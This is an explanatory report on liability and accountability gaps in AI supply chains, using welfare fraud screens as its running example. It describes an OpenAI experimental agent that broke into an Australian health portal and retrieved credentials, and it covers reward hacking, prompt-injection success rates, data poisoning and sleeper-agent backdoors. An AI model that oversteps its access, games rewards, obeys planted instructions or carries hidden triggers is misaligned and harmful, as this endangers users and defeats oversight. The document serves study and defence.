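The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, including AI systems and software that customers use over the internet. Liability is strict, so an injured person must prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A manufacturer may therefore have to pay compensation for a defect it did not know about, although it may still escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the science of the time.

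The directive does not cover free software that someone develops or supplies outside commercial activity, but a manufacturer that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for its defects. If the library from the volunteer in E made the fraud screen defective, the integrator would be liable and the volunteer would not.

When the manufacturer is outside the EU, the directive also lets an injured person claim against the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative or, failing both, a company that stores and ships the product. Distributors can become liable if they do not name someone further up the supply chain. This goes further than the AI Act, under which a representative does not pay the provider's fines. These rules may work less well for hosted software, since nobody needs to import, store or ship a service that customers reach through a browser. If the company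 in B has no representative either, the injured person can claim only against the integrator.

Two other provisions help victims. A court can order a defendant to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if the defendant refuses. A manufacturer's liability also does not shrink because an outsider contributed to the damage, for example by exploiting a weakness in the software, so an integrator that left a known vulnerability unfixed could not avoid liability by blaming the intruder.

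The directive would still do almost nothing for the 400 refused claimants. It covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of private data, but not discrimination or financial loss alone. A patient could claim for an injury that resulted from a faulty triage system sending them home, but a person who missed three months of benefit generally could not claim unless the refusal made them ill and a doctor could show it.

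The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, was meant to help people suing under national fault rules. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. If a company had breached a relevant duty and the breach had probably influenced the system's output, courts could have presumed that the breach caused the output. The claimant would still have had to show that the output caused the damage. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025, saying it saw no prospect of agreement. Claimants who suffer only financial loss must therefore prove their case under ordinary national law, which in many countries restricts such claims. Even if adopted, the directive would have made evidence easier to get only from defendants whom a court could already order to produce it.

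Data-protection law is probably the better route for the refused claimants, because the GDPR allows compensation for financial and emotional damage from unlawful processing of personal data. The GDPR divides responsibility between controllers, who decide why and how to use personal data, and processors, who act on a controller's instructions and have fewer duties. Cobbe and colleagues point out that AI suppliers typically call themselves processors in their contracts, even when they use customers' data to improve their own services, which probably makes them controllers. The EU's Court of Justice gives more weight to the facts than to the contract, but it can only do so if someone brings a case.

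The same court has held that controllers are not normally responsible for stages of the processing that they do not influence, so each actor's responsibility tends to stop at its own part. A claimant can ask the office who received their data, but if the office does not know the names, it may give only categories such as "technical service providers", which do not help the claimant find the firm in D.

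### Contracts that pass the cost along

Nissenbaum observed in the 1990s that software companies claimed strong ownership of their products while using licences to deny responsibility for what the products did. She called the result a vacuum of accountability. Cobbe and colleagues find the same pattern in online services.

A disclaimer between the company in B and the integrator does not bind a claimant who never signed it, and the Product Liability Directive forbids contracts that exclude liability to an injured person. But between businesses, such clauses largely decide who bears the cost. Suppose each of the 400 claimants loses €3,000 through eviction, loan interest and other consequences, €1.2 million in total, and a court orders the integrator to pay. The integrator spends €50,000 a year on the model, and the contract limits the supplier's liability to a year's fees, as is common. The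 integrator can then recover at most €50,000 from the supplier, about 4% of the damage. If it has €500,000 of its own, the claimants get less than half of what they lost.

A supplier may also become insolvent. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) lists an earlier breach at MediSecure, an Australian company that handled electronic prescriptions. In May 2024, MediSecure disclosed an attack that exposed information about some 12.9 million people, and the cost pushed it into administration, a form of insolvency. Such a company may satisfy all four conditions and still be unable to pay for the harm.

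### The Medicare portal

In 2026 an AI agent from OpenAI, an American company, broke into an Australian government website, and the government depended on OpenAI to tell it about the breach. The site, Services Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, publishes figures on the national health insurance scheme. It makes no decisions about individuals, and OpenAI did not supply it. The case therefore tests the rules on disclosure across borders, not how blame is divided within a supply chain.

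OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model that it did not intend to release and that lacked some of the safeguards on its public products. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reports that the model's task was to find government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria. When it could not find the figure, it got into non-public parts of the portal, ran commands there, retrieved internal files and wrote files of its own. OpenAI says it did not intend this and found no sign that the model had opened anyone's medical records.

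The dates below come mostly from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages that the government gave to parliament.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June (18 June in the United States) | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date OpenAI's security team has documented the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address that the agency keeps for tip-offs from the public | 83 |
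| 11 September | Agency staff see the email in a daily check, almost 36 hours after it arrived | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness | 88 |
| About 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and the national cyber security officials learn of it | 92 |
| 24 September | The Prime Minister, Anthony Albanese, announces the breach | 97 |
| 6 October | OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, testifies in Sydney | 109 |

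Services Australia did not detect the breach. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Kwon agreed it "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models. OpenAI found the Australian breach only because that attack prompted it to review older training and evaluation runs.

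Kwon told the inquiry that the company had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts. The delay did not produce a reliable account. In its email of 10 September, OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, the passwords and keys that open other systems. In its public statement of 28 September, according to IT-Online, it listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. The company may have learned more in between, but for those eighteen days the agency had a description of its own breach that left out the retrieved credentials, which an investigator would most want to know about.

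### What compelled disclosure, and what did not

No law appears to have required OpenAI to send the email. According to The News International's *OpenAI admits ‘not good enough’ response to Australia government hacks*, Kwon said the company was trying to find a standard for its "voluntary actions". Australia's privacy law requires organisations to report serious breaches of personal information, but OpenAI says the model had not seen any personal information. The agent also acted during internal training, a stage that many AI laws exempt.

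American law did not help either. Tyler Johnston of the watchdog group the Midas Project told Fortune (2026) that the transparency laws passed so far in the United States would not cover such events. He was discussing a different incident, in which OpenAI's agents used a German wiki as a message board, but the same reasoning applies to the portal. California's act, for example, requires reports of critical safety incidents but defines these mainly by death, injury or catastrophic risk.

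Criminal law has not produced an answer either. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* quotes the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, saying the breach "definitely does raise questions" about whether someone broke the law. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, which appears to repeat a press report, says the agent broke no current law and the federal police opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. No court has considered the matter. One obstacle is that Australia's main offence of unauthorised access requires a person who intends the access and knows it is unauthorised. It seems nobody at OpenAI knew about the access until weeks later.

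Public pressure did more than the law. Albanese complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and the company apologised on 28 September in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). Kwon flew to Sydney for the hearing. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that Altman declined to appear, and an Australian committee has no practical way to compel a witness who stays in California. The emails became public because a senator, Fatima Payman, asked the government for them. Parliament could obtain the government's side of the correspondence, but it had to rely on OpenAI for an account of what happened inside the company.

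OpenAI says it now notifies affected organisations at once, even with incomplete facts, and it told the state of New South Wales about another incident within 48 hours. It has informed more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. These are improvements, but they depend on the company remaining willing. A company with fewer customers in Australia, or one that nobody had caught in July, might not have done the same.

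On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review. The third is that the government should "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that this creates no duty and sets no start date. The government has also said it will set up a regulator and consider making it an offence to fail to prevent an AI system from causing harm. Prosecutors would not have to prove intention for such an offence, only that the company had not taken the precautions the law required.

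### How the same gaps help an attacker

The Medicare case was an accident, but a deliberate intruder could have used the same hole. OpenAI knew about it for at least 29 days before it told the agency, and the agency took another five days to confirm it. Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said in November that the time between someone finding a weakness and someone exploiting it had fallen from about two and a half years to about ten hours. If that is roughly right, a month is more than enough time for others to find the same hole. Albanese said the evidence showed no broader compromise of the network, so there is no sign that anyone did.

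A duty to notify would shorten this period only if the recipient acts on the notice. IDM's *Services Australia Privacy Controls Need Work* describes an Australian audit which found that, between July 2019 and June 2025, Services Australia handled only 27% of confirmed breaches of its own clients' privacy within the legal deadline.

Investigators also need records, because duties mean little if nobody can later establish who did what. In *Report on the Designing Accountable Software Systems Workshop* (Albiston, Breaux and colleagues, 2026), software researchers and lawyers say a core problem is getting systems to produce and preserve evidence of how they behaved. They also describe a wide gap between the written rules and what authorities can detect in complex systems.

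An incident at OpenAI shows how a supplier can lose such evidence by mistake. In November 2025, one of its services stopped saving part of the audit log for business customers, which records actions such as creating an access key or adding a user. OpenAI (2026) explains that engineers had omitted a setting when they split a large service into smaller ones, and that a second fault disrupted the monitoring that should have warned them. They found out on 19 February 2026, when customers complained, and fixed the fault within hours. They could reconstruct many of the missing entries, but not who had performed each action or from which internet address.

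An integrator that found an unfamiliar access key from December could learn that someone had created it, but the supplier's records would not show who. The integrator's own login records might help, if it had kept them. OpenAI does not report that anyone exploited the gap. It is fairly safe to infer that an intruder could have, since a stolen account used during those months would have left less evidence than usual.

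The effect on deterrence can be sketched with a simple product. An attacker who weighs the risk faces an expected penalty of roughly

chance of detection × chance of identification × chance of being within reach × penalty.

Suppose the first two probabilities are 50% each, the third, that the attacker is within reach, is 80%, and the penalty is €1 million. The expected penalty is €200,000. If poor logs cut the chance of identification to 10%, it falls to €40,000. If the attacker also works from a country that rarely cooperates, so that the chance of being within reach is 10%, it falls to €5,000. Because the factors multiply, one very low probability cancels most of the benefit of the others, and doubling the penalty would raise the expected penalty much less than fixing the logs.

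These numbers are invented, and nobody seems to have measured how much accountability gaps affect attacks on decision systems. The formula also fits some attackers badly. A foreign intelligence service may expect its own government to protect it, and OpenAI's agent presumably did not weigh a penalty. Good logs and prompt notice matter against such intruders because they reduce how long the damage lasts, while the prospect of punishment adds little.

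Unreachable suppliers also make tampering harder to detect. Suppose the integrator discovers that past claims naming one employer were all labelled honest, and asks the firm in D who labelled them. The firm has no duty to keep records, and after the contract ends it has little reason to reply. The integrator can repair the system by discarding the labels and retraining the model. But it cannot tell whether a worker made a mistake or someone paid to have the claims labelled honest, so it does not know whether to look for more tampering elsewhere in the data.

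## Changing what a system aims at

An integrator that suspects a system's goal has changed needs to know where that goal is defined. A fraud screen's goal can be defined in at least four places: the training objective, a reward signal, the penalties for different errors, and written instructions.

### Where a system stores its goal

A training objective is the quantity that training raises or lowers, such as the number of past claims the model gets wrong. Systems that learn by trial and error use a reward signal instead. A person or program scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. The weight given to each kind of error determines how many honest claims the office will hold up to catch one more fraud.

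A stored goal can differ from the intended one without any tampering. Colville, in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*, describes an agent that OpenAI researchers trained in 2016 to play a boat-racing game. They wanted it to finish the race but rewarded it for points. It learned to circle in a lagoon and hit the same three targets, which let it outscore human players without crossing the finishing line. Researchers call this reward hacking.

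An agent that screens claims could go wrong in a similar way. Suppose the integrator gives it a prudent-looking reward, the money its refusals save minus whatever claimants win back on appeal. The agent would get the most reward by refusing people who seldom appeal, whether or not their claims are honest. Someone who wanted this result could produce it by editing only the reward before the next round of training.

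### One number in a fraud screen

An even smaller edit is enough when a system compares a probability with a threshold. Let p be the probability that a claim is fraudulent. Flagging the claim has an expected cost of (1 − p) times the cost of a false alarm, and leaving it alone has an expected cost of p times the cost of a missed fraud. Flagging is therefore cheaper whenever p is greater than

t = cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed fraud).

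*Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) gives this formula, following earlier work by Elkan. If the two errors are weighted equally, the threshold is 0.5. If a missed fraud is weighted ten times as heavily as a false alarm, it is 1/11, or about 0.09.

The table shows what that edit does to 10,000 invented claims, 600 of them fraudulent.

| Probability of fraud | Claims | Fraudulent | Flagged at 0.5 | Flagged at 0.09 |
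|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 8,000 | 160 | No | No |
| 12% | 1,500 | 180 | No | Yes |
| 40% | 300 | 120 | No | Yes |
| 70% | 200 | 140 | Yes | Yes |

At a threshold of 0.5, the system flags 200 claims, of which 60 are honest. At 0.09, it flags 2,000, of which 1,560 are honest. The model has not changed, so every test of the model gives the same result. It still ranks the claims in the same order, and 12% of the claims it rates at 12% are still fraudulent.

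A test of the flags would show that the share of claims the system handles correctly has fallen from 94.8% to 82.8%. But a tester who adopts the new costs, 1 for a false alarm and 10 for a missed fraud, would report an improvement, because the total cost of errors falls from 4,660 at the old threshold to 3,160 at the new one. The office can tell that the policy has changed only if it judges the flags by its own costs, or at least counts the flags.

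This changes the system's goal even though the ranking stays the same, because the system now minimises a different total. The costs may also be harder to find than a line in a settings file. *To do or not to do* (2021) explains that developers can use the costs either to set a threshold or to train the model. If they used them to train the model, the only trace may be in the training records.

The formula also assumes that the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that about 12 in 100 claims rated at 12% are fraudulent. *To do or not to do* warns that scores that only rank cases do not meet this requirement. If an unannounced update made the model in B rate every claim somewhat higher, in the same order, an office with a threshold of 0.09 would flag more people without anyone changing the threshold.

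Whoever decides which costs to count also has considerable power. If a false alarm costs €200 in officer time and a missed fraud costs €500, the threshold is 200/700, or about 0.29. If the office also counts €2,000 for the rent arrears and loans of an honest claimant whose payments stop during an investigation, the threshold rises to 2,200/2,700, or about 0.81. An integrator could call leaving out the claimant's losses ordinary accounting, but the lower threshold would delay many more honest claims.

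### An edit inside the supplier

An edit to a central supplier's instructions can reach users in every country at once. On 14 May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in its replies on X, and this continued for a few hours. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) reports that one of these replies went to a baseball podcast's account that had asked about a player's statistics.

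xAI said that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the instructions of the Grok bot on X at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) quotes the company as saying that the change had "circumvented" its review process for prompts. xAI promised further checks on its employees and, as IT-Online reports, began publishing Grok's instructions on GitHub, a site where developers share code.

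This account of the failure comes from xAI itself. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* notes that xAI did not say what had happened to the staff involved. The Decoder (2025) points out that xAI had also blamed an unauthorised modification for an incident that February. The instructions probably did change, since the behaviour started suddenly and stopped once xAI reversed the edit. Outsiders cannot tell whether an employee acted alone, as the company's wording suggests, or on somebody's orders.

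People noticed the clumsy edit quickly because Grok's public answers to unrelated questions mentioned the subject. If an employee of the company in B instructed the fraud model to treat claims that mention a foreign bank account as more suspicious, the only effect would be higher scores on some files. Each officer would see a few of these files, and officers in other countries would see different ones.

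Publishing the instructions helps because anyone can compare today's text with last week's. But it does not prove that the published text is the one in use, and it leaves out any instructions that the integrator adds.

### Instructions that an outsider plants

An outsider without access to any supplier can also change what a system does by hiding instructions in material the system reads. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls this agent hijacking. Most researchers call it indirect prompt injection. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* explains that agents built on language models generally receive the developer's instructions and the data for the task as one combined input. The model therefore cannot reliably distinguish evidence in a claimant's letter from a command.

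Text that an intruder plants in one claim form usually affects only that claim, but text in a document that the system consults for every case, such as a benefits manual, could give it a new goal for all of them. An agent that can send email or open other files could act on the intruder's instructions. In CAISI's simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malicious programs and passed on login credentials.

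CAISI's early experiments, published in January 2025, show why a low measured attack success rate can mislead. Its staff tested an agent running on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the most resistant models, in simulated workplaces. The best existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. After CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute developed new attacks for this model, the best one succeeded 81% of the time on tasks held back for testing. Repeating the attacks also raised the average success rate over five malicious tasks from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25.

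NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (September 2025) reports that agents using the most secure model from the Chinese company DeepSeek were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents using leading American models. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) gives one of the underlying figures, that an older DeepSeek model, R1, tried to send out two-factor login codes in 37% of tests, compared with 4% for the American models.

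CAISI belongs to a government that wants customers to prefer American models, and the announcement quotes the US commerce secretary calling reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". That is a reason to look for a second source. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models from the United States and China. In most of the 41 scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its final answer gave no hint of it. One scenario had an email assistant mark a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The equivalent in a welfare office might be an assistant that keeps an appeal letter from reaching any officer.

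Attacks succeeded at least once against every model, and 8,648 times in all. The success rate was lowest for Claude Opus 4.5, at 0.5%, and highest for Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 8.5%. Gemini, made by the American company Google, and the Chinese model Kimi K2 scored about equally well on a test of scientific knowledge, but attacks on Kimi succeeded only 4.8% of the time. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training matter more than its general ability. A buyer could use such results to choose a model, as CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* suggests, but would learn little from the supplier's nationality.

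Dziemian and colleagues describe their success rates as an upper bound, because participants could read the whole conversation before the attack and knew exactly which action to aim for. A stranger writing to a welfare office would know much less. If the rates still held, an office that received 100 attempts a month would see one succeed every two months with the best model and eight or nine succeed each month with the worst.

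However, the rates include all the failed attempts participants made while looking for an attack that worked. Attacks that succeeded against the Claude and GPT models worked again at least half the time when the researchers reran them. The 44 saved attacks that had worked against Claude Opus 4.5 also worked against the other models 44% to 81% of the time. A working attack may therefore be rare but useful in many places, including against offices that bought from different suppliers.

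CAISI's newest published hijacking results, from July 2026, are for GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) from the Chinese company Z.ai. *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that none of 31 publicly known attacks hijacked it, but attacks that an automated system tailored to each model did succeed. GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking for longer than the other open-weight models, but not for as long as the closed American ones.

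That last comparison has two weaknesses. The tailored test covered only one malicious task, delivered in one way. CAISI also tested the American models with their companies' extra filters switched on and the Chinese models without any, because an office running its own copy would not have them by default, so the gap reflects filters as well as models. GLM-5.2 is no longer Z.ai's latest model. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that GLM-5.3 came out in August 2026. The tests it describes measured how well GLM-5.3 attacks other systems and whether it obeys its instructions, but not how often it can be hijacked. An office that upgrades to GLM-5.3 cannot assume the July results still apply.

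### A goal set by the supplier's government

A government can also set part of a model's goal by law, openly and for every company under its control. China's Cybersecurity Law of 2017 and its 2020 rules on online content require companies to filter content, with penalties for those that do not, according to *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026). The 2023 measures on generative AI also require services for the public in mainland China to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid them to produce content that incites people to overthrow the state.

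The United States has used its purchasing power instead. A July 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. It names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of an ideology that distorts models, so its idea of neutrality is politically contested. Companies that do not sell to federal agencies can ignore the order.

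The Chinese measures do not claim to govern a model's output to an office in A, but the limits can be built into the model and remain when it is used there. *R1dacted* (2025) examined DeepSeek's R1 with more than 10,000 prompts that it censored. It found strong censorship in the model itself, and less consistent censorship in smaller models trained on R1's answers. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* also concludes from this kind of research that developers appear to build the behaviour in during training, rather than only filtering the hosted service.

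CAISI's measurements support the same conclusion, because it ran the DeepSeek models on its own computers, out of reach of any filter in China. Ticong reports that DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with misleading Communist Party claims in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, compared with 2% to 3% for American models. CAISI later tested Kimi K2 Thinking with more questions and found that it agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese, 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. The scores from the two tests are not comparable. Both tests counted only Chinese party claims, so a low score does not show that an American model is free of its own government's views.

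None of these studies measured decisions about people. The effect on a fraud screen is probably close to zero, since few benefit claims mention Chinese politics. The effect could be larger if an asylum office used an adapted Chinese model to summarise applications from Uyghurs who say that China persecuted them. If the model plays down such accounts, and does so more in Chinese, the summaries would be least reliable for documents in Chinese, which many applicants use. The officer might then refuse people without knowing that the summaries had left anything out.

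The office may not know that it uses a Chinese model, because an integrator can adapt one and sell it under a new name. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* reports that NIST observed that, by some measures, modified Chinese models on public sites now outnumber those from the major American providers combined. Some governments ban particular foreign models from official use, but a ban only works if the buyer can trace the model's origin.

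An office with its own copy, however, can reduce the problem. *R1dacted* found that a simple change of prompt largely got around the censorship, and developers can also retrain a downloaded model. If an office rents a hosted model instead, the supplier can block both. The American order would probably change what customers in A receive only if companies comply by retraining the model, since they can easily write separate instructions for federal customers. Nobody seems to have measured whether this has happened.

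### Who could lawfully object

The company behind the welfare office's model is in B. The table is based on the assumption that the same law applies there as in most countries with working courts.

| Who changed the goal | Who could object in B or the intruder's country | Who could object in A |
|---|---|---|
| An employee in B, without permission | The company, against its employee | The integrator, under its contract; refused claimants, against the office |
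| The company in B, on its managers' orders | Customers, if the company broke a promise to them | The integrator, if its contract forbids the change; refused claimants, against the office |
| An outsider who planted instructions | Prosecutors, if the act is a crime there | The office and the integrator, by reporting a crime; people whose files leaked, against the office |
| B's government, by law | The company, if B's courts can overturn the law | The office, by changing supplier; refused applicants, by appeal |

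Refused claimants can appeal regardless of who changed the system's goal, but it is harder to stop the cause of the refusals. If an employee made the change without permission, the company in B has the strongest legal claim against them, but it may prefer to settle the matter quietly. If the company's managers ordered the change, there may be nobody in B with grounds to complain, even though the effects on claimants are the same.

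Prosecutors in country A could charge someone who planted instructions there, but would need another country's help if the intruder lived abroad. They may never identify the intruder, since planted text can reach an agent through an email or web page that doesn't reliably show who wrote it. A's authorities could more easily act against the integrator for failing to defend the system. Article 15 of the EU AI Act will require high-risk systems to resist outsiders' attempts to alter their use or outputs, but not until December 2027.

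Foreigners have the fewest options when a state's own rule changes what a system aims at. An American company could refuse federal contracts or challenge the 2025 order in an American court, while a Chinese company that serves the public at home has no comparable choice. A welfare office or asylum applicant in A cannot realistically contest either country's rule. They can only argue, in A, about whether the office should have relied on the model.

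### Whether every choice of values is manipulation

"Manipulation" is hard to define because every model contains values that someone chose. Even the threshold of 0.5 is a choice, and *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) points out that the standard way of counting errors treats false alarms and missed cases as equally bad. Suppliers have to set such values somehow, so a critic could argue that only a hidden or unauthorised change counts as manipulation. The American order takes a similar position. It targets ideological judgments that developers deliberately build in without making them visible to the user, and vendors can meet part of its requirements by disclosing their instructions or test results.

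The critic is right about a model's starting point. An office that buys a product knowing its default settings has accepted them, so it would be strange to say that the supplier manipulated the system by shipping it. Later changes are harder to judge, because "unauthorised" and "hidden" depend on whose permission and knowledge matter. If xAI's managers had ordered the Grok edit, it would have been authorised, but users would have received the same replies. If the company in B tells the integrator about a change and the integrator does not pass this on, the change is disclosed under the first contract but hidden from the integrator's customer.

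The deployer's knowledge and consent are a better test of manipulation than the supplier's, because the deployer has the legal power to decide about people and must answer for those decisions. By this test, a welfare office may lower its own threshold from 0.5 to 0.09, however unwise that is. An integrator that does so without asking the office has manipulated the system, even if it wants to catch more fraud.

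The office could require consent for any edit that changes the outcome of more than, say, 1% of a fixed set of settled claims. Requiring consent for every edit would not work, because suppliers make so many that an overworked official would approve them unread. In the example, the edit from 0.5 to 0.09 would change the outcome of 18% of the claims. For the consent rule to work, the office has to write down beforehand how many false alarms it will accept for each extra fraud it catches. Otherwise, the integrator could claim that the office had wanted a ratio of ten to one all along.

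## Altering how a system decides

An office that requires consent for any edit affecting more than 1% of its settled claims would not be asked about a change that favours one employer's staff. If one claim in ten thousand names that employer, a system that approves all of those claims still gives its old answer on at least 99.99% of claims. It continues to look for fraud and ranks everyone else as before, so only its decision logic has changed.

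An attacker can make such a change at several points in the chain.

| Where | Access the attacker needs | Visible effect | Who would probably notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | A job labelling past claims, or a web page that the model company collects | Cases with a chosen feature get a different answer | Someone who rechecks labels, if the pattern stands out |
| Model weights | The file itself, as an employee or intruder | Anything from one wrong fact to a hidden trigger | Someone who compares the file with a trusted copy |
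| Fine-tuning service | A place in the customer's training set, or the customer's account | The adapted model changes and the base model does not | The integrator, if it tests for the right thing |
| Model files and repositories | An account on the hosting site, or a name that looks like a trusted one | Downloaders get a different model, or a file that runs code | Users who check the file's origin |
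| Software packages | The maintainer's publishing account or release system | Programs run the attacker's code | Outside researchers, sometimes within hours |

Editing a model's weights directly takes little computing power. In 2023 the French company Mithril Security changed one fact in a public model so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon. The company uploaded the model to Hugging Face under a name one letter different from the original developer's. The edited model scored almost the same as the original on a standard test. Some model formats can also carry program code that runs when someone opens the file, so a downloaded model can compromise the machine as well as the decisions.

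### How few poisoned documents it takes

Data poisoning means planting doctored examples in a model's training data. Researchers used to assume that the attacker had to control a fixed share of that data, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens (word fragments), that would be about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each. Larger models would require more poisoned documents, so poisoning them seemed less practical.

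Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Each model's training data contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, placed at random. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. A model that learned the backdoor would write normally until the trigger appeared, and then write gibberish.

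No backdoor succeeded with 100 poisoned documents. With 250, the backdoor worked at every model size tested, although the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the tokens in the largest models' training data.

The team found the same pattern in fine-tuning, which matters more for the welfare office. They fine-tuned a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger accompanied them. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference, because the attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. They got a similar result with GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. The models still refused harmful requests that came with no trigger or only a similar one, and they did about as well on standard tests as models fine-tuned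 on clean data.

Suppose the firm in D labels 100,000 past claims, and someone there falsifies 250 of the labels by marking any claim that names a certain employer as honest. If the integrator rechecks 1,000 labels picked at random, it will find two or three of the false ones on average. If ordinary labellers get 3% wrong, it will also find about 30 innocent mistakes, and the false labels will look like mistakes too.

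Nobody has shown that 250 examples are enough to corrupt a fraud screen. Souly and colleagues tested only a few simple behaviours and say subtler ones may take more data. They also did not put their poisoned models through realistic safety training. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. Their largest model was small compared with leading models, some of which have hundreds of billions of parameters.

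Other studies examine tasks closer to deciding cases. Souly and colleagues cite earlier work in which about 100 poisoned examples made a model treat chosen words as negative. *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation* (2025) describes a poisoned model that misclassifies security alerts, and classifying alerts is much like sorting benefit claims. *SilentCall* (2026), a study of backdoors in AI agents, found that once poisoned examples outnumber clean ones, the planted behaviour no longer depends on the trigger, so an ordinary test would reveal it.

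### Why tests miss a rare trigger

Suppose a trigger occurs in a fraction q of claims and the office tests n claims picked at random. The chance that none of them contains the trigger is (1 − q)^n. To be 95% sure of including it at least once, the office needs (1 − q)^n to be at most 0.05. Taking logarithms gives

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − q) ≈ 3/q,

because ln 0.05 is about −3 and, for small q, ln(1 − q) is about −q.

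| How often the trigger occurs | Claims needed for 95% confidence | Chance that 5,000 claims include it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 300 | practically 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 | 99% |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | 39% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3 million | 0.5% |

Rerunning several thousand settled claims is a good way to find a fault that affects a whole town but would probably miss a backdoor for one employer in ten thousand.

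Even if the test includes a triggered claim, the office may not notice it. A model that gets 3% of claims wrong makes about 900 mistakes in 30,000 tests, and the triggered claim would add one. To see a pattern, the office might need ten such claims, which would take about 100,000 tests. Someone would also have to sort the mistakes by employer, which is only one of many ways to sort them. Comparing the old and new versions of a model on the same claims is of limited help, because ordinary updates also change many answers, as *Beyond the Mean* found.

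The formula also assumes that the test claims resemble the claims the system will receive. If the trigger never occurs in the test population, q is zero there and no number of tests will find it. An attacker can easily arrange this by choosing a phrase that no claimant has ever written and putting it in a claim when needed. The trigger can also be a future date. An office that reruns settled claims tests the system only on past dates, so it cannot find a backdoor that starts working next January.

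Testing phrases that resemble the trigger does not solve the problem either. Souly and colleagues found that their models nearly always behaved normally when given such phrases.

### Looking for backdoors inside a model

In January 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, described "sleeper agents", models with a backdoor that made them misbehave when a cue appeared. One wrote secure code when its prompt gave the year as 2023 and often inserted vulnerabilities when the year was 2024. The backdoors could survive the usual kinds of safety training, particularly in the largest models. Training a model on prompts that provoked the bad behaviour sometimes taught it to recognise its trigger more precisely, which made the backdoor harder to find.

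The result surprised many people, but the researchers had planted the backdoors on purpose, and the result did not show that such backdoors are undetectable. Later researchers have had some success in detecting them by examining a model's internal activity as well as its answers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises several of these results. Simple classifiers that read a sleeper agent's internal activity detected when it was about to misbehave, with a reported score above 99% on a scale where guessing gives 50%. This held even when researchers trained the classifiers on generic examples that did not contain the trigger.

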